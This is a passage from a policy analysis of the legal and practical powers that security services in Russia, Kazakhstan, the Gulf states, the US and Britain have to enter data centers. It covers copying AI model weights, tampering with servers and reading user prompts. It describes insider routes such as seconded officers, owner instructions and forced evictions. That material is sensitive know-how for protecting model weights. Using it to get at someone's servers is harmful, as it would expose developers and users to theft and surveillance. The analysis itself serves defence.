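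Providers must also identify every customer. Stanislav Rumyantsev, a Russian technology lawyer, notes that the government designed the identification procedure for Russian companies, so foreign ones have to buy hosting through local representatives or intermediaries. Rumyantsev (2024), in *Russia Introduced New Requirements For Hosting Providers*, also reads the law as excluding colocation, because a landlord who supplies no computers isn't providing computing power. He warned, however, that the authorities hadn't published guidance on this point.

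A later law supports his reading. Since March 1, 2026, Russian law has defined a data center as a complex of buildings or rooms with the utility systems needed to house equipment that stores or processes data. *The law regulating the operations of data centres has been adopted* (2025), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, quotes the drafters as wanting to separate running a data center from hosting, storage and processing. The firm also says that data-center operators will no longer need a telecom license. Because that license carried SORM duties, the change may remove one way that SORM could apply to an operator that only rents out space.

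The duty to store records and give the FSB access also covers organizations that have their own communications network and an autonomous system number, which identifies a network when it announces its internet addresses to other networks. Meduza lists data centers among the organizations that may fall into this category, along with banks, universities and companies such as Gazprom. A colocation provider in this category could therefore have to give the FSB a SORM connection even though it owns none of the servers. If the provider has no such network, the telecom company that carries its traffic must still provide a connection.

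The data-center law adds little else that bears on intelligence access. It creates a register and lets the government set requirements for data centers and their operators, including on information security. Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) reports that joining the register is voluntary, so it gives the state much less power over operators than the register of hosting providers does.

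### Fines, a misread order and copies of databases

A July 2025 law raised the penalties for companies that don't install SORM. Companies now face fines of 0.001 to 0.003 percent of annual revenue, with a minimum of 1 million rubles, and their managers can be fined up to 500,000 rubles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Orders Banks to Install Surveillance Systems by 2027*.

Even at the top percentage rate, a company's fine would exceed the minimum only if its revenue were more than 33 billion rubles. The minimum is a fifth of what Tsaplin says the cheapest equipment costs, so a small company that considered only a single fine might choose to pay it. The Record's *Russia upgrades rules for its digital spy system to better track citizens* quotes Timofei Dubrovskikh, a researcher at the digital-rights group RKS Global, on consequences that aren't in the penalty table: licensing problems,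 slow approvals and extra inspections. He thinks these could put a small operator out of business.

Many small operators seem not to comply with the SORM requirements. Mikhail Oseevsky, the head of the state telecom company Rostelecom, has said that a great many don't. He runs a large competitor, so he has some interest in saying so, but one would also expect noncompliance when the equipment costs more than the fine.

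In May 2026 Russia's digital ministry published an order on SORM that journalists widely misread. The newspaper Kommersant reported that the order expanded the data telecom companies must collect and hand over to include passport details, tax numbers, bank accounts and locations. Meduza's *Russia’s digital ministry expands the list of user data* (2026), The Record and Rzeczpospolita repeated the claim.

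Meduza then rechecked the documents and corrected itself. Telecom companies were already giving the FSB all of these data under a 2018 ministry order. The 2026 order applies to the owners of other networks, such as banks and data centers, and gives them a technical procedure for passing the data on, which they had lacked. It didn't change the list of data required from them, because a government decree had fixed that list almost three years earlier and a ministry can't amend such a decree.

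The correction makes the order less alarming for phone subscribers, but the order is still bad news for data centers because it specifies how to carry out a duty that previously had little practical effect. The owners of these networks must keep records of their users for three years. The records cover users' identities, locations, purchases and activity in the organization's systems, as well as what their devices exchanged automatically with those systems. If a Russian company ran an AI service on its own servers, this would include its users' accounts, logins and requests. If it only rented servers to a foreign developer that ran the service, the developer would hold most of those records, and the Russian company would have little to store beyond traffic data and records on its own customers.

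The third change concerns stored data, not SORM equipment. Since April 1, 2026, the FSB has been able to demand free copies of organizations' databases if it needs the information for its work. While the change was still a bill, Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (December 2025) explained that security and law-enforcement agencies normally obtained such databases through court decisions. Now an order from the head of the FSB, a deputy or the head of a regional office is enough. The only exception Meduza identifies is for databases that the FSB already reaches through SORM.

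One route to a tenant's data therefore no longer involves a judge, and an FSB official decides whether the agency needs the data. The bill does require the FSB to destroy its copy once it has served its purpose, and it prohibits copying that interferes with the organization's lawful business.

Russia's Civil Code describes a database as a systematized collection of independent materials, such as articles or court decisions, that a computer can find and process. An AI developer's prompt logs would probably count as a database. Model weights fit that definition less well, because the numbers in a trained model aren't independent materials in any ordinary sense. The developer could argue that its weights aren't a database only if someone told it about the demand. Encryption would protect it better, as long as the developer alone held the keys.

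A presidential decree of November 2, 2026, requires private data-center owners to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity and to hand it over within a day if a government subcommission orders it, according to CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026). Ukrainian drones had hit several data centers in October, including three owned by the internet company Yandex. TechRadar's *Russian data centers ordered to save 10% of capacity for state use* (2026) presents the beneficiaries as government systems, but the decree's stated aim is to support information resources that belong to Russian citizens and companies.

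The decree gives no one a right to read or alter a tenant's machine, but it could get a tenant evicted. Kommersant's *ЦОДы в доле* (2026) cites an unnamed telecom market source as saying that commercial data centers are almost full. If so, the reserve would often be capacity that a customer is already using. A foreign developer might have 24 hours to leave, and someone else would be wiping, moving or unplugging the machines in a hurry. That would give an agent a very good opportunity to handle a particular server without attracting attention.

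### Getting from the network to the server

SORM equipment copies network traffic and collects records from the operator's systems. If the developer encrypts its connections, the FSB can't get readable weights or prompts this way, but it can guess from the volume of traffic when users are busy or when a large file is moving. Officers can do this from their own hub, so they have one less reason to visit the data center.

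The FSB would have to use its general powers to reach the server itself. *Federal Law on the Federal Security Service of the Russian Federation* (2012), circulated by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, translates the FSB's statute as it stood at the end of 2011. Parliament has since amended the statute, most recently to add the database power, so some details may have changed.

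Article 13 lets officers enter the premises of any organization "without hindrance" if they have sufficient grounds to suppose that someone is committing or has committed a dangerous act there that falls within the FSB's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction includes espionage, and an officer looking for a pretext might well treat a foreign company's locked server as suspicious. The FSB must notify a prosecutor within 24 hours of entering premises that belong to citizens. The article doesn't mention notice for company premises, so officers who entered a data hall might not have to tell anyone.

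A judge might not be involved beforehand either. Under Article 9, counterintelligence officers need a court's approval for measures that restrict the privacy of communications or of the home. Opening a computer in a commercial building does not restrict the privacy of anyone's home. It might restrict the privacy of communications if the computer holds users' messages, but a server used only to train a model may hold none.

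Article 15 of the Russian statute obliges organizations to assist the FSB in its duties, in terms about as open-ended as China's. But the sentence imposing this duty names only state authorities, enterprises, establishments and organizations, while the Chinese law also binds citizens. Article 13 refers to confidential cooperation with individuals who consent to it. A technician could therefore in principle refuse an FSB officer's request, though it would be harder to refuse a boss who was passing it on.

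The same article gives the FSB an express power to have hardware installed, which the Chinese laws lack. Companies that provide communications services must, when the FSB asks, add "additional hardware and software" to their equipment and create whatever other conditions it needs for its technical measures. This power is the legal basis for SORM. But it binds communications providers and concerns their own equipment, so it plainly covers a phone company's switch but probably not an AI server in a rented rack, especially now that lawmakers have separated data centers from telecom services.

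To find a legal basis for adding a part to a rented server, the FSB could try to combine this power with the 2023 hosting law, which covers computing power. The FSB helps to interpret that law because the ministry needs the security services' agreement to its requirements. Combining the two would stretch both texts. Neither law mentions secretly altering a customer's machine, and a public requirement that all hosting companies modify their servers would defeat the secrecy. Article 13 fits a covert operation better. It permits the FSB to use "special methods and means" in intelligence and counterintelligence work, and the FSB defines those methods and means in its own internal rules.

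The FSB may also find it easier to place its own technician with an operator than to persuade an existing one to help. Article 15 allows it to second officers to any state or private organization whose head consents, and they remain on military service while they work there. Article 13 lets it use other organizations' documents to conceal its officers' identities. An officer could therefore join the operator's staff with a real badge and a maintenance schedule, and the tenant would see only another employee on the access list.

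The head of the company can legally refuse a secondment, but also needs the regional FSB office to approve the company's SORM plan. Anton Nesterov, who researches Russian surveillance, told Meduza that companies settle the technical details with their FSB "supervisor", and that the FSB might let a company that falls under several SORM regimes install a single system. A manager who relies on the FSB's goodwill to avoid buying the same equipment twice has a good reason to accept a secondment.

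The FSB's mission is also broad enough to include stealing AI models. Article 12 directs it to gather intelligence for Russia's security and to strengthen the country's economic, scientific, technical and defense capacity. A developer's model weights would serve all of those aims, so an officer could copy them without claiming that the developer was a spy, except perhaps to justify entering the building.

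An operator or tenant that objected could complain to a higher FSB office, a prosecutor or a court, and claim compensation for damage. These remedies are better than anything in China's intelligence law, but a company can only challenge what it knows about, a weakness the Industry Dialogue noticed in SORM.

### Kazakhstan and the other buyers

Few Western AI developers would host a model in Moscow, because American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of Russia and sanctions make it difficult for Western companies to do business there. Russia matters to these developers more because other countries have bought its SORM system, and some of those countries hope to attract American hardware.

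Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, concluded in *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) that Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Cuba and Nicaragua had very likely acquired SORM-type technology from Russian suppliers, including Citadel, Norsi-Trans and Protei. The study covers interception equipment for communications networks and doesn't show that any of these governments has tampered with a server. But a country that buys this equipment also tends to need rules that require operators to install and connect it and allow the security service to use it directly.

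The purchases could also give Russia access through the equipment. A Russian supplier that maintained and updated it would remain subject to Russian law, including the duty to assist the FSB. A tenant in Almaty might then have to consider Russia's security service as well as Kazakhstan's. This possibility is inferred from the supply chain, and no one has publicly shown that it has happened.

Kazakhstan is the most important case for AI. The National Security Committee (KNB) is the country's successor to the Soviet KGB. Kazakhstan's communications law requires telecom companies to give investigative agencies the technical means to intercept communications. The 1995 law on the national security agencies also gives officers a right to enter premises. As in Russia, the interception and entry powers are separate. The interception system gives the KNB access to the line outside the building, and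 the entry power could let its officers into the server hall.

Kazakhstan has also tried to overcome encryption, the main limit on SORM. In July 2019 internet providers began telling customers in the capital to install a government security certificate on their phones and computers. A device with the certificate would trust an intermediary that decrypted its traffic, read it and re-encrypted it before sending it on. The government called this a test and stopped it within weeks, and Apple, Google and Mozilla then changed their browsers to reject the certificate. The government tried again in December 2020, and the companies blocked the new certificate too.

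The method works only on devices that accept the certificate. An AI developer decides what its own servers trust, so it could refuse the certificate and keep its link to a Kazakh data center private. It couldn't protect local users who had installed the certificate, and their prompts might be readable in transit. Kazakhstan's government has twice tried and failed to read encrypted traffic in bulk, so it has some reason to look for the same information at the server, where it is readable during processing.

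Kazakhstan's government wants much more computing power in the country. In November 2025, around the time of a summit in Washington between the United States and the Central Asian states, it announced plans to obtain up to $2 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Foreign customers might rent some of that capacity. American officials who license the exports would then have to consider who can enter the data centers as well as who buys the chips.

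Russian companies are also interested in Kazakh data centers, for a different reason. After the drone attacks of October 2026, they began looking for backup sites that don't depend on Russia's power and communications networks. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) cites industry sources who say some companies have already started moving workloads abroad, though the amount seems to be unknown. The November decree also allows the temporary use of foreign computing capacity to keep Russian systems running, if the FSB agrees.

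An American developer could therefore share a hall with a Russian tenant whose technicians visit under an FSB-approved arrangement. Shah and Feldman express a similar fear about Chinese tenants in American colocation halls, but here the host state's own service has a right of entry and buys surveillance equipment from Russia. Encrypted links would protect the developer from most of what a SORM box can do, but not from a KNB officer who entered the hall and asked the operator which rack held the Nvidia servers.

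## State ownership and security powers in the Gulf

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He also controls G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the country's biggest AI data-center project, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Unlike a Kazakh security officer, who would have to approach an operator from outside, he can instruct G42's managers as the company's owner.

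The Gulf states also have security, telecom and cybercrime laws that can apply to data centers. These laws matter most for foreign companies, which the state doesn't own, and for individual technicians. For a company like G42, ownership probably matters more than any statute.

### The Emirates' unpublished security law

The State Security Apparatus, the UAE's main security service, operates under Federal Law No. 2 of 2003, which the government amended in 2011. The constitution requires every law to appear in the Official Gazette within two weeks of signature. The government told a UN rapporteur that it had published this one, but Human Rights Watch (2019) could not find the law or the amendment in the gazette or elsewhere online. In July 2022, the UN Committee against Torture asked the government to publish the law, and Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the government had never made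 it public. An official text on UAE Legislation, a government site, cites the law by name, which confirms that it exists.

Outsiders know the law only through leaks. The Emirates Detainees Advocacy Center, which campaigns for Emirati prisoners, published a copy, and MENA Rights Group's *The UAE State Security Apparatus* (2022) analyzes it article by article. Human Rights Watch also obtained an unpublished copy, but not the 2011 amendment. MENA Rights Group and Human Rights Watch describe the main powers in similar terms, which suggests that the text is genuine, but the amendment could have changed any part of it.

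Article 20 of the Emirati law is the most relevant to data centers because it lets the service set up security offices in companies that the government has invested in, as well as in ministries and embassies. An officer stationed at a data-center operator would soon know which racks belong to which tenant and who works the night shift. Russia's FSB can also place officers inside companies, but only with the consent of the company's head. Neither account of the Emirati law mentions a consent requirement.

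The 2003 law is less clear about entry. Article 24 lets officers stop and search people and search their homes, but MENA Rights Group reports no separate power to enter commercial buildings. The United Arab Emirates did publish the law's predecessor, *Federal Law No. 4 on State Security* (1974), which let officers enter and search "dwellings and public places". A locked server hall is neither in the ordinary sense. An officer might rely instead on Article 13 of the 2003 law, which permits any activity that serves the service's mission, within the limits of that law and others.

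It's also uncertain who has to assist. The 1974 law obliged government employees and "any related person" to help whenever the service required it. Under the 2003 law, decisions by the head of the service bind the security agencies and "relevant bodies in the state", and government authorities must hand over any files it requests. A private data-center company might count as a relevant body. If it doesn't, the leaked law, as the two organizations describe it, has no general duty to assist like the one in China's Article 7.

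No judge approves any of this beforehand. The service reports only to the president of the UAE, and its own officers decide whom to search. Its head can hold a suspect for 60 days, and for another 30 after that, before a prosecutor sees the case. He can also deport a foreign suspect at any time. These powers apply to people suspected of acts against the state, and refusing to open a server rack isn't obviously such an act. But the list includes anything that would "weaken the position of the state", and an officer could stretch that phrase to cover a refusal.

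The service has milder ways to apply pressure, which would probably work better on a technician. Human Rights Watch reports that people need security clearance to get a job or a trade license, including in the private sector. Three of the people it interviewed said that private companies had hired their relatives and soon fired them, citing the security service. In 2017, presidential decrees moved control of foreigners' entry and residency to a new authority headed by security officials. A foreign engineer who refused to help could therefore lose his job and his right to stay in the country without being charged with anything.

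One activist described officials offering to renew a relative's identity documents if she would spy for them. This is a single account of the surveillance of a family, but the same kind of offer would work on a data-center technician who needed a residence permit.

An operator that tells a tenant about a visit from the intelligence services could be committing a crime. Article 22 of the UAE's cybercrime law, which took effect in 2022, sets a prison sentence for using the internet to give an organization documents or data that may harm the state's interests or reputation. MENA Rights Group worries about journalists and human-rights defenders, but the wording would also cover an operator emailing the visitors' log to a customer in California. The operator would also have little chance of contesting the visit because, according to Human Rights Watch, neither citizens nor residents can appeal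 a decision made on state-security grounds.

Data-center tenants in the UAE cannot rely on the telecom regulator for independent protection. The Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Federal Law by Decree No. 3 of 2003* (2003), an English version of the UAE's telecom law, puts the sector under a general authority and a supervisory committee. In 2017 the head of state security in Dubai became chairman of that authority's board, so a telecom company that received a questionable request from his officers would have had to complain to a regulator he chaired.

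### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's Presidency of State Security, created in 2017, runs domestic intelligence. It answers to the prime minister, a post that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has held since 2022. The 1992 Basic Law protects communications from surveillance except where other laws allow it.

A 2007 Saudi cybercrime law requires the communications regulator, not data centers, to give the security agencies technical support when they investigate computer crimes. But the regulator also registers cloud providers, so a provider that ignored its request for help would be refusing the body that lets it do business. A company could try to challenge an order in the administrative courts, but they can't hear cases about acts of sovereignty, and the government might well argue that a national-security order is one. Saudi Arabia, like Bahrain, has worked on a scheme for hosting some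 data under foreign law, but an ordinary data-center tenant remains under Saudi law.

Article 59 of Qatar's 2006 telecom law requires service providers to comply with the security authorities' national-security requirements and, if the regulator orders it, to develop their networks to meet them. This resembles the duty behind Russia's SORM, though the article doesn't specify equipment or a permanent line to the security service. It doesn't require a judge to approve these demands. A company that only leases racks could argue that it isn't a telecom provider, but a 2014 cybercrime law also requires service providers to give investigators data and help them collect it.

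These Saudi and Qatari provisions concern information and networks. They neither expressly permit an agency to alter a customer's server nor forbid it. This gap may make little practical difference, because in both countries, as in the UAE, the state owns the companies building the national AI capacity.

### How an owner gives instructions

An owner can get someone into a data center without a legal order. In the running example, suppose the AI developer rents servers from an Emirati operator that the national security adviser controls. The adviser could have the chief executive hire a particular technician, approve a contractor or schedule an hour of maintenance. These are ordinary business decisions, so the operator's lawyers would have no legal order to review. A technician sent to replace a part may not know why he is doing it.

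If the developer later asked, the operator could truthfully say that it had received no government demands. To prevent this, a contract would have to cover shareholder instructions as well as legal orders, and the operator's managers would still have to be willing to report their own owner.

In Abu Dhabi, family ties make it hard to separate the company G42 from the State Security Apparatus. The service reports to the president, whose brother controls G42. The president's son, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, became head of the service in 2016 and deputy national security adviser in 2017, and MENA Rights Group still named him as head of the service in 2022. He is now crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) reports that Microsoft set out its spending plans for the UAE at an official meeting between Sheikh Khaled and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The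 plans came to more than $7.9 billion from 2026 to 2029.

G42 probably comes under the security law as well. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, has been a shareholder, which would make G42 a company the government has invested in. The service could then open an office there under Article 20, though it may already have all the access it wants.

Because one family controls both the security services and the data-center operator, the state also has a reason for restraint. If a Chinese intelligence officer ruined a data center's reputation, the losses would fall mostly on other people. Sheikh Tahnoun would be risking his own company, its supply of American chips and a project on which the country's economic plans depend. He might still decide that a leading model's weights were worth the risk, but he would have to weigh those losses before giving the instruction.

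### Who runs Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The cluster is meant to reach 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build it and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Khazna Data Centres, a unit of G42, is developing the site. Cisco supplies network security and Nvidia supplies the servers.

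The announcement does not specify what "operated" covers. If Oracle's staff run the servers and control the doors to the data hall, an Emirati official would have to persuade or deceive an American company to get in. If Khazna, a company under Sheikh Tahnoun, keeps control of the doors, power and cooling, it can let people in even though Oracle runs every machine.

The UAE's data-center workforce probably depends heavily on foreigners. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article on the American law and security site Just Security, cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia. The figure is for AI specialists and may not hold for electricians or guards. The Emirati state issues foreign staff their residence permits, whoever employs them, so Oracle could not protect even its own engineers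 from deportation.

An intruder would have to find the right machine. The analysis firm TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip Nvidia server draws about 140 kilowatts, so the first 200 megawatts would power about 1,400 servers containing about 100,000 chips.

The project may also become attractive to the UAE's State Security Apparatus because of the prompts it processes, apart from any interest in model weights. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster will have the capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Many of the prompts would then come from people inside the UAE, and the agency's documented targets are mostly people inside the UAE and their relatives.

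### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain is Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it, and the crown prince chairs it. The state-security agency also reports to him as prime minister, so he can direct both the operator and the agency that might seek its assistance.

In November 2025 Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia, with xAI as the main user. Here too, the state's access depends on who controls entry to the servers. If Humain's employees maintain them, the company's chairman can instruct those employees. If xAI leases only the building and brings its own staff, the state has to bypass xAI's staff or use its legal powers over xAI's local subsidiary and employees.

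Humain's buildout has so far been much smaller than its announcements. The company once spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025, and that some government services reportedly use them. In May 2026 its executives described ambitious plans on a popular Saudi podcast but gave few specifics, and some listeners mocked them for it.

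### What the United States asked for in return for chips

Export controls are the main way Washington could set rules for these data centers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized 35,000 Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. It attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements." American law generally keeps the details of export licenses confidential, so a tenant can't check whether those requirements covered visitors, maintenance staff or inspections.

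For the UAE, a new rule has largely replaced that arrangement. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on July 10 and lets three groups receive advanced chips without a license. They are the UAE's government agencies, two Emirati companies (G42 and its cloud business Core42), and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries. Other recipients in the UAE, including other state-owned corporations, still need a license or an approval of their own.

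The published rule does not specify who may operate the servers, enter the building or inspect it. It also does not require hardware attestation anywhere, including at Stargate UAE, where attestation has been reported to be compulsory. A confidential license, a government agreement or a private contract could still require it.

The approval for government agencies names the defense ministry and the armed forces and does not exclude intelligence services. If the State Security Apparatus counts as an agency, it can apparently import its own AI servers. It could then run a stolen model on them, and its officers could take apart an identical machine before touching a tenant's. This is an inference from the rule's text, and the rule leaves in place separate restrictions on certain uses and users.

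The rule gives American companies one practical defense by letting them import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers in the UAE without individual licenses. A tenant that owned the cameras and sent the images abroad would have a record of who had opened a rack, provided the operator allowed it and nobody interfered with the connection.

G42 and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they have to apply to keep it. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42.

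American ownership of G42 would weaken Sheikh Tahnoun's ability to give the company instructions as its owner and would put more of its conduct under American law. But its buildings would remain in Abu Dhabi, and its technicians would still need Emirati clearances and permits. If the government kept even a small stake, Article 20 would still let the security service open an office in the company.

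### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies said the deal was backed by a binding agreement, developed with the US and UAE governments, that committed them to secure and responsible use of AI. The New York Times reported at the time that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

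The public announcement described these assurances in general terms and didn't specify who could enter a server hall or what would happen if the Emirati security service asked to. Microsoft's board seat lets it question G42's managers and see the company's major decisions, but a director wouldn't necessarily learn that someone had added a name to the night-shift roster.

Microsoft also depends on G42 for space. In November 2025 the two companies announced that Khazna would provide another 200 megawatts of capacity in the UAE. Microsoft can employ its own server technicians in a Khazna building and encrypt everything on the disks, but its landlord belongs to the group that the national security adviser controls.

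### Leakage to China and the threat of losing the chips

Most American critics of these deals worry about China more than about the Emirati security service. The State Department has hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, which may reflect G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress have echoed intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Just Security argues that the July rule makes it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips remotely, because the limits on remote access were in export licenses that no longer apply. It also predicts that model weights will become harder to protect, since the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf.

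That article describes "state-backed Emirati companies like G42" as free to buy millions of chips, which makes the rule sound broader than it is. Only G42 and Core42 have that freedom, and only until April unless Washington extends it. Companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there still need a license for the chips wherever they are. But renting time on someone else's servers isn't the same as importing chips, so the criticism about remote access mostly stands.

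A tenant's fears about the host state and about China overlap, because China could get a model's weights without its own agent in Abu Dhabi if the UAE copied them and later traded the copy. There is no public evidence that the UAE has done this with any company's model, but its legal and ownership powers make it possible. The strength of the critics' case depends on how much one trusts the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China.

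Supporters answer that American companies will run most of the hardware. The preliminary deal of 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 chips a year, with reportedly only a fifth going to G42. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a paper for the American think tank New Lines Institute, Hussain (2026) adds that the UAE has the Gulf's only export-control system for goods with both civilian and military uses. He proposes putting location trackers in the chips, requiring regular reports on where they are, and making future shipments depend on past compliance. On this view, the UAE would lose its chip supply if Washington caught it cheating, and it has invested too much to take that risk.

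The threat would probably deter the UAE from shipping chips to China, because a tracker or an inspector can detect a missing server. It's a weaker deterrent against tampering with servers or copying model weights, because neither leaves anything missing for them to detect.

The July rule also removed much of the leverage Hussain had in mind. Washington can no longer make each shipment to G42 depend on how the company handled the last one, though it can let the approval lapse in April or change the list. Critics doubt that the current administration would use even those powers. Just Security points out that the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. A host government might reasonably expect some patience if evidence of tampering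 emerged, although the purchase doesn't prove that Washington would ignore it. But chips need replacing every few years, and a later administration could be much less forgiving.

### The projects in late 2026

Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due to start running this year. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes that phase as almost finished and quotes a state AI company executive who says work never stopped. Reuters reported in September that the rest of the campus will now probably become a network of smaller sites around the country, some underground. G42 said the work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

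A different kind of physical danger prompted the redesign. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahraini sites again in July.

Spreading the servers across many sites may protect them from missiles but make them harder for a foreign tenant to watch. A dozen sites would need a dozen sets of trusted guards and engineers instead of one, giving the American companies more reason to leave routine work to local staff. Officials are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. If a foreign developer rented space there, the Emirati armed forces would have an ordinary security reason to control the entrance.

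## Orders served case by case: the United States, Britain, Australia, Germany and India

Section 702 of the American Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) creates a duty worded much like China's. It lets two senior officials direct a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect a foreigner's communications. But a Chinese officer can rely on a standing duty that binds everyone, while the American officials must send a written directive to a particular provider, which can ask a court to set it aside. Britain, Australia, Germany and India also serve orders on particular companies. Who must approve an order varies considerably, and in Australia and India an intelligence agency doesn't need a judge's approval.

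### Section 702 and American data centers

Congress passed section 702 in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without a warrant for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret, approves the types of intelligence and the handling rules for up to a year at a time. The agencies then choose the targets, nearly 350,000 a year according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

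Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026) lists the approved types as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. A private company's AI model weights don't obviously fit any of these, though officials could try to use the "foreign governments" type if the developer had close ties to one. FISA counts companies as persons, so a foreign developer could be a target, as could its users.

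A provider that gets a directive must help in a way that keeps the collection secret, and the government pays for the help. The provider can petition the court, which must normally rule within 30 days. If it refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask the court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt. Yahoo challenged a directive under a temporary 2007 forerunner of section 702. The government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and it lost on appeal in 2008.

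A later challenge succeeded in 2022, when the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company was not a provider under the statute. The appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times later reported that the dispute concerned data centers for cloud computing. The law at that time covered companies with access to communications, and a company that housed other people's encrypted servers could argue that it had access only to the hardware.

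In April 2024, the act that renewed section 702 for two years expanded the definition to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The act exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. A colocation landlord with keys to the server hall seems to fit the new definition even if it can't read anything on the servers.

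Critics thought the definition also covered far too many other people. Senator Ron Wyden and civil-liberties groups warned that it could include an office landlord, or a cleaner with a key to the room where the router stands. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, which, if the Times was right, meant data centers. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the text, but Congress didn't adopt his version that year.

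A directive must be for collecting communications, so the government couldn't use one to alter a model to give wrong answers. It could perhaps use one to make a data center attach a device that copies users' prompts as they arrive.

FISA's older parts deal with physical access more directly. They let the surveillance court authorize a secret search of premises, or the installation of a surveillance device, if a judge finds probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The order can direct a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person", which in a colocation hall would be the operator, to help and to keep the operation secret. An independent developer from abroad shouldn't qualify as a foreign power, but the statute does include entities that a foreign government directs and controls, so Sheikh Tahnoun's G42 would be more likely to qualify than a startup in Toronto.

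### What Congress did in April 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Early on April 17, Republican leaders in the House tried to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one. A dozen Republicans blocked the first and 20 blocked the second, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. Congress instead extended it to April 30.

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, in a bill that also banned a central bank digital currency. The Senate wouldn't accept that, so the next day Congress passed a second stopgap of about six weeks. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 47 on June 5 against taking up the House bill. The House then rejected another short extension by 218 to 198, and the law lapsed on June 12. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Key US surveillance law expires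 after Congress fails to agree on extension* (2026) attributes the final failure to a row over President Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, as acting intelligence chief.

This argument was mainly over whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages, and hardly any of it concerned foreigners or data centers. The House bill would have added monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for breaking the search rules. None of the changes that Banner and Backbone lists would have narrowed the 2024 definition of a provider.

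The lapse did not stop the collection either. The surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the existing orders expire on March 17, 2027. Providers must still comply until then, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). It is less clear whether the government can serve a first directive on a data center that had none before June.

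The lapse gave companies some leverage. Before the first deadline, Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that some telecom carriers might stop participating for fear of lawsuits. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that collection hadn't fallen substantially, but he wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies wouldn't start refusing to cooperate. As of November 18, Congress hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill.

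The FISA powers most useful for getting into a server hall did not lapse with section 702. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) points out that the act's provisions on individual surveillance and physical search have no expiry date. The article argues for letting section 702 go, but it is right about the statute's structure.

### British warrants and technical notices

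Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly allows hacking under equipment interference warrants, which authorize "interference with any equipment for the purpose of obtaining" communications or other information. A telecom operator served with one must take "all steps for giving effect to the warrant" that officials tell it to take, as long as they are reasonably practicable. The act's definition of a telecom operator is broad enough to include many cloud companies, because helping customers store communications counts as a telecom service. A landlord that leases only racks and power has a better argument that the definition excludes it.

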